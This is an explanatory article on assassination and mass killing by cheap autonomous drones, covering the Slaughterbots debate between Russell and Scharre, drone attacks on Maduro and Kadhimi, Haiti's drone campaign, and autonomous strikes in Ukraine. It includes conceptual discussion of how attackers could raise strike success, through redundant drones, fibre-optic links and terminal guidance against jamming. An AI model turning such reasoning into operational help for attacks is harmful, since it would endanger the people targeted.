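# Targeted Killing and Assassination by Cheap Autonomous Drones

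## The film "Slaughterbots" and the argument behind it

An autonomous drone is an unmanned aircraft that flies itself. Since the mid-2010s, a group of artificial intelligence (AI) researchers and arms-control campaigners has warned that small, cheap autonomous drones, armed to attack people, would make it easy to kill chosen individuals, or everyone of a chosen kind, in very large numbers. Some defence analysts accept the campaigners' claims about the technology but dispute most of their other claims. The warning reached a wide public in November 2017 through the short film *Slaughterbots*, and much of the later argument goes back to it.

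### Terms, and three different tasks

International law has no recognised definition of targeted killing, as Alston (2011) pointed out in *Using International Law to Combat Unlawful Targeted Killings*. Philip Alston, a law professor at New York University, was the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions until 2010. That year he submitted a study, Alston (2010), *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, which describes how a few states had adopted targeted killing, sometimes on other states' territory. Alston defines targeted killing as intentional, premeditated and deliberate lethal force used by a state or its agents, or by an organised armed group in a war, against a specific individual who is not in their custody. The definition excludes police shootings in sudden confrontations, soldiers firing at whoever is in the enemy trench,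 and executions of prisoners.

According to Alston (2010), in *Statement of U.N. Special Rapporteur on U.S. Targeted Killings Without Due Process*, targeted killing can be lawful, but usually only in armed conflict and against fighters or civilians who directly take part in the fighting. Alston's wording does not cover killings by a lone attacker or by a terrorist cell outside any war. The debate over cheap drones is largely about such attackers, so it needs a broader definition: deliberate, planned lethal force against a person selected in advance who is not in custody, whoever the killer is.

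Assassination adds a political motive. Penn CERL (2022), a centre for ethics and law at the University of Pennsylvania, reproduces a US Army legal memorandum that describes assassination as the murder of a targeted individual for political purposes. The word "murder" matters in Washington because US presidential orders have forbidden assassination since 1976, as the Lieber Institute's *Assassination in the Law of War* recounts. Lawfare's *George Will on Drones, Assassination, and Targeted Killing* sets out the view of Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser under Ronald Reagan, that a lawful killing could not be an assassination. On that reading, the government that ordered a strike may call it a targeted killing while the government that lost a minister calls it an assassination. In ordinary usage, assassination simply means killing a chosen person, usually a leader, an official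 or an activist, for political reasons.

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and the main force behind the film, compared such weapons to chess programs in his 2022 essay *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*. Programmers write a chess program, but the program computes its own moves, in positions nobody has seen before. An autonomous weapon likewise picks its target from what its camera records after launch, which the person who launched it could not have known. A remotely piloted drone is not autonomous, however small or deadly, and neither is a drone with terminal guidance, which is software that steers it over the last stretch to a target a person has already picked.

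People use the phrase "drones that hunt people" for three tasks that differ greatly in difficulty. The easiest is hitting a person whom a human has already identified and pointed out. The software has to follow one patch of a moving image and steer towards it.

Finding anyone in a given category is harder, because the software must decide without human supervision whether the figure on camera belongs to it. The difficulty depends on the category. Ordinary detection software can recognise a human being. A uniform identifies people only while they are wearing it. Religion and party membership are often not visible, so an attacker would need a list of members with pictures.

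To find one named person, a drone must match a face against a stored picture and reject everyone else, and the chance of a mistake grows with the size of the crowd. In a hypothetical case, the software mistakes one in every 1,000 strangers for the target, and the drone passes 1,000 strangers before it reaches the right person. The chance that it attacks none of them is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%.

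### What the film shows and who made it

*Slaughterbots* runs for just under eight minutes and has two storylines. In one, the chief executive of a fictional arms company demonstrates a palm-sized drone on stage. It recognises faces and carries a small explosive charge, which it uses on a mannequin. He tells the audience that nuclear weapons are obsolete because a $25 million order of his drones can kill half a city. The other storyline follows a series of massacres by unidentified attackers, whose victims include members of the US Congress and university students in several countries. Russell then appears as himself and warns that allowing machines to choose to kill humans would be devastating to security and freedom.

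The film began with a one-page outline by Russell, little of which survived. Space Digital, a film and digital effects company, developed the script and came up with the sales pitch, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, paid for the production. Crowder (2017), interviewing Russell for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought the drone in the mannequin scene was remote-controlled, but Russell replied that every drone was computer-generated, including the one in the executive's hand. The film shows what its makers feared and proves nothing about what any machine could do in 2017. Russell wrote in *Issues in Science and Technology* that many of his colleagues in AI nevertheless thought the sales pitch was real.

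Russell wanted a film because slides and open letters had failed to convey his worry, which was the large numbers in which autonomous weapons could be used. Officials kept misunderstanding it. A senior Defense Department official once assured him that, according to the department's experts, there was no risk of autonomous weapons taking over the world like Skynet, the malevolent computer network of the *Terminator* films. The film premiered in Geneva in November 2017, at a meeting under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which states have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. The Russian ambassador asked angrily why the meeting was discussing science fiction that could not exist for another 25 or 30 years. The film had more than 70 million views online by the end of 2018, according to *Drone Swarms*, a study in the US government's publications archive. A 2021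 sequel, *Slaughterbots – if human: kill()*, depicts such weapons in the hands of any group with a grudge against a person or a population, and it calls for a treaty prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people, as Jones (2021) explained in *Special Newsletter*.

### Russell's argument

Taken apart, the case that Russell makes in the film and in his writing around it has five premises:

1. All the parts of a small autonomous weapon already exist.
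2. The weapon needs no pilot, so money alone limits how many an attacker can send.
3. Mass production makes each one cheap.
4. Defences cannot stop them.
5. The attacker can stay unknown.

From these he concludes that autonomous weapons will become cheap, selective weapons of mass destruction.

Paul Scharre, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, replied in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* on 22 December 2017. He had earlier led the working group behind the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017) praises the film as propaganda but rejects its argument. Scharre identified four assumptions in the film, quoted in Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018): that governments will mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no effective defence exists, that governments cannot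 keep military-grade weapons from terrorists, and that terrorists can mount large coordinated attacks. He rated them from "questionable, at best, to completely fanciful".

Scharre's list does not include the claim that the parts exist, and he and Russell hardly differ on that point. Russell told Crowder that his field could, within a few months, build a single drone that would fly into a building, find a particular person by face and hand over a rose. He said a small, mass-produced, armed version would need a wartime crash programme and perhaps two years, but no research breakthrough. Scharre thought the technology for crude autonomous weapons was already too widespread to keep from terrorists.

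Three years after the film, a sceptic commenting on the forum post *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety* observed that nobody seemed to be publicly developing such drones, and inferred that they were neither that easy to build nor that useful. The lack of public development is fair evidence about demand but weaker evidence about feasibility, since armies mostly want weapons that can also destroy vehicles and fortifications.

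Russell pointed to Libya, where, according to a UN report, Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones hunted down retreating fighters in 2020. Brookings' *Applying arms control frameworks to autonomous weapons* noted that what happened there remains unclear, and Turkey denies using the drone in that way. The Kargu-2 is as big as a dinner plate, and even if the UN's account is correct, the episode would show a drone finding members of a class rather than a named person.

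### Pilots and price

The argument depends mostly on the premise about pilots. Russell told Crowder that Google can serve a billion customers without a billion employees because a computer repeats a step as many times as the program specifies, and that killing by software would scale in the same way. Attacking 10,000 people at once with remotely piloted drones takes close to 10,000 pilots, and somebody has to recruit them, train them and trust them to keep quiet. Drones that need no pilots would remove that obstacle.

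Russell himself acknowledged a limit to this argument. He said an attacker with small quantities "may as well" use human pilots, because for the time being they are more effective, and that autonomy becomes necessary only at tens of thousands of drones. A drone's ability to choose its own target therefore adds little when the target is one minister, but it is necessary for killing a whole category of people. However, even a single attacker has a reason to want software to guide the drone over the last stretch of its flight, because jamming can drown out the pilot's radio signals, as the war in Ukraine has shown.

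Russell speculated openly about price, finding it "not hard to imagine" that a tiny armed quadcopter could one day be mass-produced very cheaply. Scharre objected that governments would have to set up the production line, and he saw no good reason to expect them to build tiny drones for mass killing. Russell's argument does not depend on governments intending mass killing, however. He told Crowder that autonomous weapons "automatically" become a means of it because their owner can send out any number of them. A state that bought a million small anti-personnel drones for ordinary fighting would therefore be able to carry out a massacre.

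In January 2018, Russell, Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark replied to Scharre at length in the same magazine. They maintained that autonomous weapons could plausibly become weapons of mass destruction. Their claim concerns what large stockpiles would make possible. It doesn't establish how likely such stockpiles are, so the reply doesn't resolve Scharre's doubt about that.

### Defences and the three-drone sum

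The executive in the film claims that nothing can stop his product. When asked whether he agreed, Russell replied that a salesman would say so, but that he knew of no effective countermeasure, despite more than a decade of Pentagon effort. Scharre called the idea that people would be helpless against such drones a farce. He wrote that every military technology has a countermeasure, that the US government was already working on many ways to bring down or disable small drones, and that "something as simple as chicken wire" would defeat the ones in the film. The film shows larger drones opening the way for smaller ones, which Scharre proposed countering with layered defences.

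Part of this dispute is about probability. Russell wrote in Issues in Science and Technology that a weapon that works 80% of the time is good enough by military standards, and that anyone worried about failure could send three instead of one. He had told Crowder that even 50% would be fine. If each drone has a 50% chance of success and failures are independent, at least one of three will succeed 87.5% of the time (1 − 0.5³). At 80% reliability, the figure is 99.2%.

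The calculation assumes that the drones fail independently. If a drone fails half the time only because the target is then behind a screen that no such drone can pass, three drones fail on the same occasions as one, and the chance of success stays at 50%. Most real cases would fall between full independence and this extreme. If the screen is up half the time and each drone otherwise works 80% of the time, one drone succeeds on 40% of occasions and three on 49.6%, and no number of drones raises the figure above 50%.

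Russell's remedy is sound for a faulty motor or a missed detection, but chicken wire is a different problem because it stops every drone of the same design. Which kind of failure matters more depends on the target. A head of government lives and works behind defences that each drone would have to get past, and a failed attempt would alert the guards. A city's population has no such protection, and Russell objected that defensive drones would have to be stationed nearly everywhere an attack might come. Someone planning a massacre also does not need any particular victim to die, so a weapon that fails half the time is good enough. The premise that defences fail is therefore stronger for mass killing than for the assassination of a well-guarded leader.

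### Who would do it, and whether they could hide

Scharre's remaining two objections, by contrast, grow stronger as the number of drones rises, because they concern what terrorists can obtain and organise. His final contribution to the exchange, CNAS's *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (February 2018), argues that people who agree on what is technically feasible can still disagree sharply about what will follow, and that these disagreements have as much to do with politics and institutions as with engineering. By then armed groups had sent 13 homemade drones against a Russian air base in Syria and three remote-controlled boats against a Saudi-flagged oil tanker in the Red Sea. Scharre (2018) expected more such attacks, at larger scale, with more autonomy and eventually with swarming, in which many drones coordinate with one another. But he did not think it likely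 that non-state groups would reach a scale at which "weapons of mass destruction" would reasonably describe their drones.

Anonymity, which drives the film's second storyline, also becomes harder to keep as the number of drones grows. One drone may leave investigators little evidence, but producing a hundred thousand requires suppliers, a factory or large workshop, money and many people, any of whom may talk. A state could do this in secret, though it has more to lose from discovery. Russell's premises about cheapness and concealment are each plausible on their own, but production on the scale that lowers the price also leaves traces.

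Russell's conclusion also includes the word "selective". He wrote in Issues in Science and Technology that a properly programmed swarm could kill all the males between 12 and 60 in a city, or every member of an ethnic or religious group. Selective mass killing means killing many people chosen by identity or group while sparing others nearby. Russell thought this selectivity might make small autonomous weapons worse for security than other weapons of mass destruction. They would leave buildings standing, and a conflict could grow from ten deaths to a thousand to a hundred thousand without crossing any obvious line. He describes swarms, but many separate drones launched at once could do the same without coordinating. They would still need a way to tell who belongs to the group. Sex and approximate age are at least partly visible, but to target a religious group the attacker would need names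 and faces, and the small error rate in the crowd example above would apply to every search.

### Killing at random, or killing one person

The most recent full restatement of the argument no longer assumes that the drones select particular victims. Choussat (2026), a researcher at the Center for AI Safety writing in the online magazine *AI Frontiers* in July, accepts that telling friend from foe on a battlefield still takes a human, because current software can't cope with camouflage, decoys and the presence of friendly troops. But a drone sent to kill civilians indiscriminately only has to recognise a person, which is far easier than the tasks the film depicts. Choussat therefore thinks that ethics and armies' preference for more discriminating weapons hold such drones back more than engineering does. He expects weaker states seeking a deterrent to be more interested in them than the great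 powers, and thinks these states might also pass the drones to terrorist proxies.

This fixes the technical side of Russell's argument but weakens its point. A weapon that kills indiscriminately has to compete with older ways of doing the same, as several readers said when the article appeared on the forum LessWrong as *Drone WMDs Don't Need Any New Technology*. One argued that a terrorist bent on random slaughter has cheaper and simpler means. Another thought that identification would remain the critical limit, because almost everyone who fights wants to kill certain people and protect others living among them. A third doubted that a terrorist group could do the long testing such a project would need without an intelligence service noticing. Choussat replied that random killing is enough for someone who merely wants to threaten a population, that software that doesn't distinguish between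 targets will always be cheaper than software that does, and that groups unable to develop such drones could smuggle them in once major armies mass-produced them. The last reply is his best, but it makes the danger from terrorists depend on states deciding to mass-produce the drones.

The reader who saw no sense in using drones for random massacre did see a use for them in the assassination of prominent people by disaffected civilians with engineering skills and patience. That forecast fits Russell's concession about small numbers. Such an assassin needs only one or a few drones, not a factory, and can identify the victim by eye through the camera instead of relying on a machine that chooses its own target. Attackers had apparently tried something similar in Caracas in August 2018, nine months after the film's premiere, when drones carrying explosives went off near a parade where Venezuela's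 president was speaking.

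## Drone attacks on leaders and other chosen people

### Caracas, August 2018

On 4 August 2018, Venezuelan President Nicolás Maduro was speaking at a military parade in central Caracas when a drone exploded in the air near the troops. About 14 seconds later, a second drone crashed and apparently blew up beside an apartment building 400 metres from the stage. Maduro was unhurt and later said he had mistaken the noise for fireworks. The explosions injured seven National Guard members, according to CNN (2019), which called the incident the first known attempt to kill a head of state with a retail drone.

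Maduro appeared on national television within three hours and said, "They tried to assassinate me today" (Forero and Vyas, *Venezuela Says Drone Attack Targeted President Maduro*). He blamed the Venezuelan far right and the president of Colombia, whose government denied it. His interior minister said that guards had jammed the drones' radio signals, so that one went off course and the other fell out of control. A group calling itself the T-shirt Soldiers claimed responsibility, as did Salvatore Lucchese, a former police chief. Lucchese told Reuters that he had largely organised the attack, but then wrote that he "didn't do anything".

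Many people suspected a hoax. An exiled opposition leader called the attack a farce staged to justify persecution, and John Bolton, the US national security adviser, suggested that Maduro's government had wanted a pretext. According to the trade news site UAS Vision, anonymous firefighters blamed a gas tank in the apartment building. At first nobody could produce footage of any drone. David Smilde of the Washington Office on Latin America, a human rights group, thought the attack was too amateurish to be the government's own work (WOLA 2018). This argument is weak because a clumsy fake would have served Maduro just as well.

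The investigative website Bellingcat found better evidence in two videos, one of a drone exploding in mid-air and one of a drone dropping beside the building where the fire broke out. Photographs of that building show a hole in the wall near the point of the crash. Bellingcat concluded that someone had tried to attack the parade with two drones, both probably carrying explosives. DroneDJ's *Analysis supports claim drones were used in assassination attempt of President Maduro* quotes Bellingcat's conclusion that nobody could say who had sent them without further information.

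Two weeks after the attack, the Star Tribune carried a Bloomberg report about a meeting in Bogotá that April. According to the report, a mostly civilian group showed dissident Venezuelan officers videos of armed drones being tested on a Colombian farm and proposed joining forces to kill Maduro. The officers, who wanted to capture him and put him on trial, found the group unprofessional and declined. In March 2019 CNN interviewed a man who said he had helped to organise the attack and who supplied videos of practice flights in rural Colombia. He described the group as army defectors and others. The two accounts differ about who took part but agree on the farm and the aim.

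He said that people steered the drones by remote control, and that the attack failed because the signal blockers that protect the president came back on and set off the explosives too early. The government also attributed the failure to jamming. The plotters and their intended victim had little reason to agree, so the jamming is probably the most reliable part of either account. US officials who had seen the intelligence told CNN they had come to believe it was a real attack that went wrong. Juan Guaidó, then leader of the opposition, still suspected an inside job.

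### The Caracas trials

The police arrested six people within hours, and two days after the explosions the prosecutor general announced that the two pilots were in custody. By 22 August he put the number of suspects at 43. Sequera (2022) reported for Reuters that a court sentenced 17 people four years later, including the former opposition lawmaker Juan Requesens, who received eight years. His family denied that he had any part in the attack. Twelve of the 17 received 30 years, the maximum, and the Spanish-language site ALnavío printed their names. Three more people received 30 years that December, according to AFP's *3 get 30 years' jail for drone attack on Venezuelan leader* (2022). A UN working group had already called the arrests of two of those three arbitrary.

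These convictions are weak evidence of who flew the drones. Emirlendris Benítez and her husband were arrested at a checkpoint the day after the attack, apparently for giving a taxi ride to people the government suspected. Security agents beat and suffocated her and forced her to have an abortion, according to Caracas Chronicles' *What We Know About the Venezuelan Prisoners Being Released* (2026). According to the same article, agents seized María Auxiliadora Delgado only because her brother, a military officer, was accused of paying for the attack. Amnesty International (2023) listed both women's cases as politically motivated arbitrary detentions.

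Both women left prison in August 2026, seven months after a US military intervention toppled Maduro. Local 10's *Venezuelan political prisoners being released, some after brutal physical abuse* (2026) reported that Benítez could barely believe it. Some of the others may well be guilty. One of them, Juan Carlos Monasterios, described himself in a government video as one of the bombers, though a confession made in Venezuelan custody is weak evidence.

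### Baghdad, November 2021

Before dawn on 7 November 2021, drones carrying explosives attacked the home of Iraq's prime minister, Mustafa al-Kadhimi, in the Green Zone, the guarded government district of Baghdad. Kadhimi escaped unhurt, but six of his guards were wounded. The Iran Primer's *Role of Iran Proxies in Kadhimi Attack* reports three drones. The official inquiry counted two, one that landed on the roof without exploding and one that blew up in the courtyard.

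The attack followed a disputed parliamentary election, and Iraqis immediately suspected militias backed by Iran. The head of US Central Command also blamed them. Speaking to his cabinet about the attackers, Kadhimi said, "We know them well," but he named nobody, according to BBC's *Iraq PM says his would-be assassins have been identified* (2021). Three weeks later, the national security adviser said the inquiry had not identified the party responsible and asked the public for tips, according to Rudaw's *Iraqi officers arrested for failures in PM attack probe*. The arrests in that report were of officers who had failed in their duties, not of attackers.

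Nobody claimed the attack, and militia media called it a fake. Washington Institute's *Muqawama Meltdown, Part 2* quotes a spokesman for Kataib Hezbollah, one of the militias, as saying there were "many less expensive ways" to hit Kadhimi's house. Middle East Eye's *Betrayed by Iran?* describes a report by investigators who judged that the attack was a warning. They thought the drones' operator was probably behind earlier attacks in Erbil and Baghdad that year, and a suspect was eventually identified. If the attack was a warning, its failure to kill Kadhimi doesn't show whether such drones can kill a prime minister.

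### Belgium and Haiti

On 9 October 2025, police in Antwerp arrested three young adults whom prosecutors suspected of planning a jihadist attack on politicians. The foreign minister said that the Belgian prime minister, Bart De Wever, was one of the targets. Prosecutors said there were signs that the suspects meant to use a drone to carry a load. No attack had taken place. The allegation shows that would-be attackers may now think of drones, but not whether these three could have carried out their plan. The arrests also show that investigators can find a small group before it acts.

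In Haiti, by contrast, the state is the attacker. Since March 2025, Haitian security forces and private contractors working with them have used small explosive drones to attack the gangs that control most of Port-au-Prince, including their leaders. Human Rights Watch counted at least 1,243 deaths between 1 March 2025 and 21 January 2026. At least 43 of the dead were adults who reportedly did not belong to a gang, and 17 were children. These bystanders make up about 5% of the total, but the true share could be much higher, because it depends on who decides which of the dead were gang members.

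On 20 September 2025, exploding drones aimed at a gang leader killed at least eight children in Simon Pelé, a poor district of the capital, where he was preparing to hand out presents for his birthday. The pilots could see through a camera, but this did not protect people near the target from the explosions.

Stuart Russell conceded that an attacker working on a small scale may as well use human pilots. In the Haitian campaign, pilots took part in killing more than a thousand people in under eleven months, but they did so over many separate operations, with a government paying them and no need to hide. The campaign therefore does not show that a secret group could kill as many people, or that anyone could do so in one afternoon. Its legality depends largely on whether the fighting amounts to an armed conflict.

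Journalists have also died in drone strikes away from any front line. In August 2024, a strike on a car near Sulaymaniyah in northern Iraq killed two Kurdish journalists. Press-freedom groups blamed Turkey, which denied it. The suspected weapon was a military drone, much larger and more expensive than the drones used in Caracas. It is unclear whether the attacker knew who was in the car. Drone pilots have hunted individual civilians in Kherson, though that Ukrainian city is on the front line.

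### Who chose the victims, and who was caught

There is no sign that a drone chose its own victim in any of these cases. In Caracas the attackers knew where Maduro would be giving a speech, and in Baghdad the attackers knew where Kadhimi lived. Leaders are unusually easy to find because their addresses and many of their appointments are public. An assassin who can send a drone to a known location has little use for facial recognition software.

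Terminal guidance might still have helped in Caracas, if jamming did defeat the attack, but a person would still have picked the target.

Drones have a mixed record of keeping attackers anonymous. The organiser whom CNN interviewed has never been publicly identified, and eight years later it is still uncertain who else took part. But his group had shown its videos to a roomful of officers months before the attack, and someone later infiltrated the officers' own conspiracy. The Baghdad attackers left an unexploded drone on the roof, which investigators could compare with drones from earlier attacks. Politics may have protected these attackers afterwards as much as technology did. The prime minister said he knew who they were but did not name them, perhaps because he was afraid of them.

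Governments can also arrest people too readily. Iraq had named no culprit after three weeks, but its inquiry may have been more honest than Venezuela's, which had suspects within hours. When it is unclear who sent a drone, a government can use that doubt to jail people it already wanted to jail. The debate over *Slaughterbots* hardly covers this danger and is mostly about whether the guilty will escape.

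### Drones compared with guns and bombs

The best record of older methods is *Hit or Miss?* (2009), by the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken, which covers assassination attempts on national leaders from 1875 to 2004. It counts only attempts in which the attacker discharged the weapon, and it leaves out coups. Of the 298 attempts, 59 killed the leader, or about one in five, according to *Do Assassinations Change History?*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research.

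The weapon made a large difference. Attackers used guns in 55% of attempts and explosives in 31%. Jones and Olken found that guns killed the leader about 30% of the time, while explosive devices that went off did so only 7% of the time. The drones in Caracas and Baghdad were, in effect, flying bombs, so explosives are the natural comparison. If a drone attack has a 7% chance of killing its target, two attacks will both fail 86% of the time (0.93²), so the two failures were to be expected.

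Two failures do not show that drones are worse than guns either. If each attack had the gun's 30% chance of success, both would still fail 49% of the time (0.7²). It would take nine straight failures for that probability to fall below 5%. Drones may also do better than older bombs, because a pilot can correct his aim until the last moment, while a roadside bomb has to wait for the leader to pass. The pilot can also stay well away from the bodyguards, which a gunman usually cannot, so people who would never attempt a shooting might attempt a drone attack. Cheap drones could then lead to more assassinations even if each attempt were less likely to succeed than one with a pistol.

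Jones and Olken also asked whether assassinations matter politically. Because leaders who are attacked differ from other leaders, they compared successful attempts with failed ones. They reasoned that once the weapon has gone off, luck largely decides whether the leader dies. Countries were 13 percentage points more likely to move towards democracy in the year after an autocrat's assassination than after a failed attempt. Assassinations also affected the intensity of small-scale conflicts. One death can thus change the course of a country, so cheap drones are dangerous even if they never kill thousands. However, the finding is an average over very different countries and does not reliably predict what an assassination would do in any one of them. The attempt on Maduro in Caracas failed, dozens of people went to prison, and he ruled for another seven years.

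These figures are hard to apply to drones because the cases are so few and poorly documented. Most plots that the police stop quietly or the plotters abandon never become public. Known cases also lean towards famous targets, because an explosion near a president makes the news everywhere, while the killing of a village activist may not. Governments have reasons to inflate what they report, as Maduro's did when his communications minister announced that someone had detonated one of the Caracas drones from the United States. PRIO, the Peace Research Institute Oslo, noted that the Caracas incident can be read as evidence either that assassination by small drone is possible or that political actors consider the idea believable. Bellingcat's videos favour the first reading, but they cannot show how often such an attack would succeed.

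Assassins still use older weapons, even against people who make drones. Bussey (2026), in *Moscow, Kyiv assassins hunt weapons bosses*, reported in August that attackers had used car bombs and guns against executives and engineers of drone manufacturers in the war between Russia and Ukraine.

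## What the war in Ukraine shows about cheap drones and autonomy

The war between Russia and Ukraine is the largest test so far of several of Russell's premises, especially that small armed drones are cheap, that software can replace their pilots and that defences cannot stop them. Both armies rely on first-person-view (FPV) drones, which are small, cheap aircraft. The pilot sees through the drone's camera and often flies it, carrying explosives, straight into the target.

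### Price, numbers and hits

Russell's premise about price has held up well. A basic FPV drone cost roughly $500 in 2025, and Ukraine's defence ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million of them that year. At that price, the $25 million order in *Slaughterbots* would buy 50,000 drones, although they would be larger than the film's and each would need a pilot.

Roman Kostenko, a Ukrainian member of parliament, told the New York Times in 2025 that drones caused about 70% of all casualties on both sides. The Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research group, relayed a Ukrainian radio-warfare expert's report that FPV attacks along highways caused 70% of the injuries seen at one medical facility near the eastern city of Pokrovsk, but one clinic near a heavily attacked road is weak evidence about the whole front. Short-range drones cause a much smaller share of civilian casualties, because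 missiles, long-range drones and glide bombs cause most deaths in cities. That share was 19% in October 2026, according to the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026).

Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, estimated in February 2025 that 60% to 80% of Ukraine's FPV drones never reached their targets, but that small drones still accounted for 60% to 70% of the Russian equipment Ukraine was damaging or destroying. If 30% of FPV drones get through, Ukraine spends about $1,700 on drones for each one that reaches its target, which is still very little for a weapon that can disable a tank.

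A drone that reaches a person doesn't always kill them, either. UN monitors counted 68 civilians killed and 380 injured by short-range drones in October 2026, so about 15% of the people hit died. In the film, nearly every drone that reaches a person kills them.

### Jamming, cables and terminal guidance

The pilot of an ordinary FPV drone sends commands and receives video by radio. Jamming tends to work best at the end of the flight, when the drone is close to the jammer and so low that hills or buildings weaken the pilot's signal. A pilot can therefore control the drone for several minutes and then lose the video seconds before impact.

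Both armies responded to jamming by replacing the radio link with a thin fibre-optic cable, which the drone unwinds behind it. Jamming does not affect the cable, but the cable can snag or break, and every drone still needs a pilot.

They also turned to terminal guidance, which can finish an attack even if the radio link fails. Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026), a Ukrainian investigation of Russia's long-range weapons, reports that Russia already uses drones and missiles that lock on to a target automatically and keep homing after they lose contact with the operator. Navigating by camera now costs less, but the investigation points out that American Tomahawk cruise missiles already did it in the 1980s.

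In the best-known estimate of what such software adds, Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, wrote that autonomous navigation makes a strike three to four times more likely to succeed, raising the success rate from 10–20% to 70–80% (*Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*). The multiplier matches those rates only if the starting rate is close to 20%, since 70% is seven times 10%. The estimates also come from a war rather than a controlled trial, and units that receive the newest equipment may have the best pilots.

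Even a smaller gain would matter, because a jammer, like chicken wire, can stop every drone of the same design at once. Software that works without a radio link removes the drones' shared weakness to jamming, so it helps an attacker with many drones even more than the single-drone figures suggest.

Bondar also reported that software could now recognise targets in combat from an average of about one kilometre away, up from 300 metres, and could detect some decoys and camouflage that deceive the human eye. This partly contradicts Choussat, who thought current software could not yet handle camouflage and decoys. But Bondar added that the software needs constant updates as the enemy changes its methods. Her figures also mostly concern military equipment, which is easier to recognise than soldiers, who may look like anyone else once they take off their jackets.

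### Zaporizhzhia, 6 July 2026

With terminal guidance, a person still picks the target. On 6 July 2026, Russia apparently left that choice to software in an attack on Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine. A small winged drone flew towards a petrol station, crashed into a wall and exploded. The shrapnel killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men. *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* (Yildirim, 2026) names the men as Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48.

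Seven weeks later, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026) reported the findings of Ukrainian drone experts, officers and forensic investigators. They found that people had programmed the drone to fly to that particular petrol station. Once it was close, it selected its exact target itself, most likely the propane tanks, which its software had learned to recognise. That last step makes it an autonomous weapon, though a narrow one, because people had chosen the location.

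Investigators inferred this from several pieces of evidence. The drones had cameras but no antennas. Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) reports that about six were flying together and none was sending radio signals. Drones that send no radio signals can't coordinate by radio, so these were probably a group of separate drones and not a swarm. The wreckage contained small commercial Nvidia computers, which cost a few hundred dollars. The one from the fatal attack was unencrypted, so investigators could see the terrain images that kept the drone on course and the code that listed its types of target.

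The code is the most important part of this evidence, because a drone without an antenna might just be flying to fixed coordinates. Only Ukrainian officials have described the code, and Ukraine has an interest in how the world sees Russian weapons. Nvidia confirmed that photographs of the wreckage showed its product, but this doesn't establish what the software did. Meduza noted that the photographs in the New York Times showed other drones, not the one that killed the three people. Russia has not acknowledged the incident. Bondar, whom Kramer interviewed, still considered the computer the best proof that Russia was experimenting with autonomous targeting, and said these would be the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a system.

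The attack was not a targeted killing. According to The Insider, a Russian investigative news site, the drone was searching for gas tanks and missed them after failing to get round a building near the station. Three people died because of where it came down. Nothing in the evidence suggests it could recognise any of them, or that anyone had tried to make it do so. But similar software can be trained to recognise the category "person", and the attack shows that at least one army is willing to test such weapons in a city full of civilians.

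### Earlier cases, in Libya and near Bakhmut

Before Zaporizhzhia, people who thought autonomous weapons had already killed usually cited the Kargu-2 drones in Libya, as Russell did. The retreating fighters there were troops of Khalifa Haftar, a commander at war with the government in Tripoli. The UN panel of experts on Libya reported in March 2021 that the Kargu-2 could attack without a data link to an operator.

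The panel described what the Kargu-2 was programmed to do, but did not establish that any particular one was choosing its own targets when it attacked, or that it killed anyone. A person can also steer a Kargu-2. The evidence for Zaporizhzhia is considerably better because it includes a date, a place, three named victims and some wreckage, though it comes from one side of the war.

A third case is closer to the fear behind *Slaughterbots* than either of these. In June 2026 New Scientist reported a Ukrainian test from about two years earlier. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports that a manufacturer confirmed ten quadcopters had flown towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered. Two Russian soldiers reportedly died. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near Chasiv Yar and treats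 it as unconfirmed. A manufacturer also stands to gain from a reputation for advanced weapons.

If the account is accurate, these were anti-personnel autonomous weapons. They did not need to tell friend from foe, because whoever launched them picked an area where everyone was presumed to be an enemy. They resemble Choussat's weapon for indiscriminate killing more than Russell's selective one. Even so, ten drones killed two people, and the test was a one-off.

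Ukraine says Russia has been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026, and Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said his country was testing them in Crimea. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that battlefield incentives will lead armies to remove humans from targeting entirely. Drone pilots are scarce and have become prime targets, so armies have reasons unrelated to mass killing to do without them.

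### Kherson

Human pilots have been deliberately killing civilians with drones in and around the southern city of Kherson for more than two years. Russian forces hold the left bank of the Dnipro River and send short-range drones across it. The UN's *Report of the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine* (2025) describes drones pursuing people on foot and in vehicles, sometimes over long distances, then dropping explosives on them or crashing into them. Pilots have also hit ambulances, fire crews and homes. One woman told the commission that she could not hang her laundry outside because it would show that people lived there.

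The commission concluded that the attacks amounted to the crimes against humanity of murder and forcible transfer of population. It based its finding of intent largely on the drones' cameras, which let pilots see whom they were attacking, and on the videos that Russian units or people close to them posted online with threats and mockery. For its report, which also covers deportations, the commission interviewed 226 people and established where 247 videos were filmed. It did not visit Kherson on that mission, as Euromaidan Press (2025) pointed out, and Russia answered none of its 35 requests for access, information or meetings. It also could not complete an investigation of Russian allegations that Ukrainian drones had attacked civilians in occupied territory.

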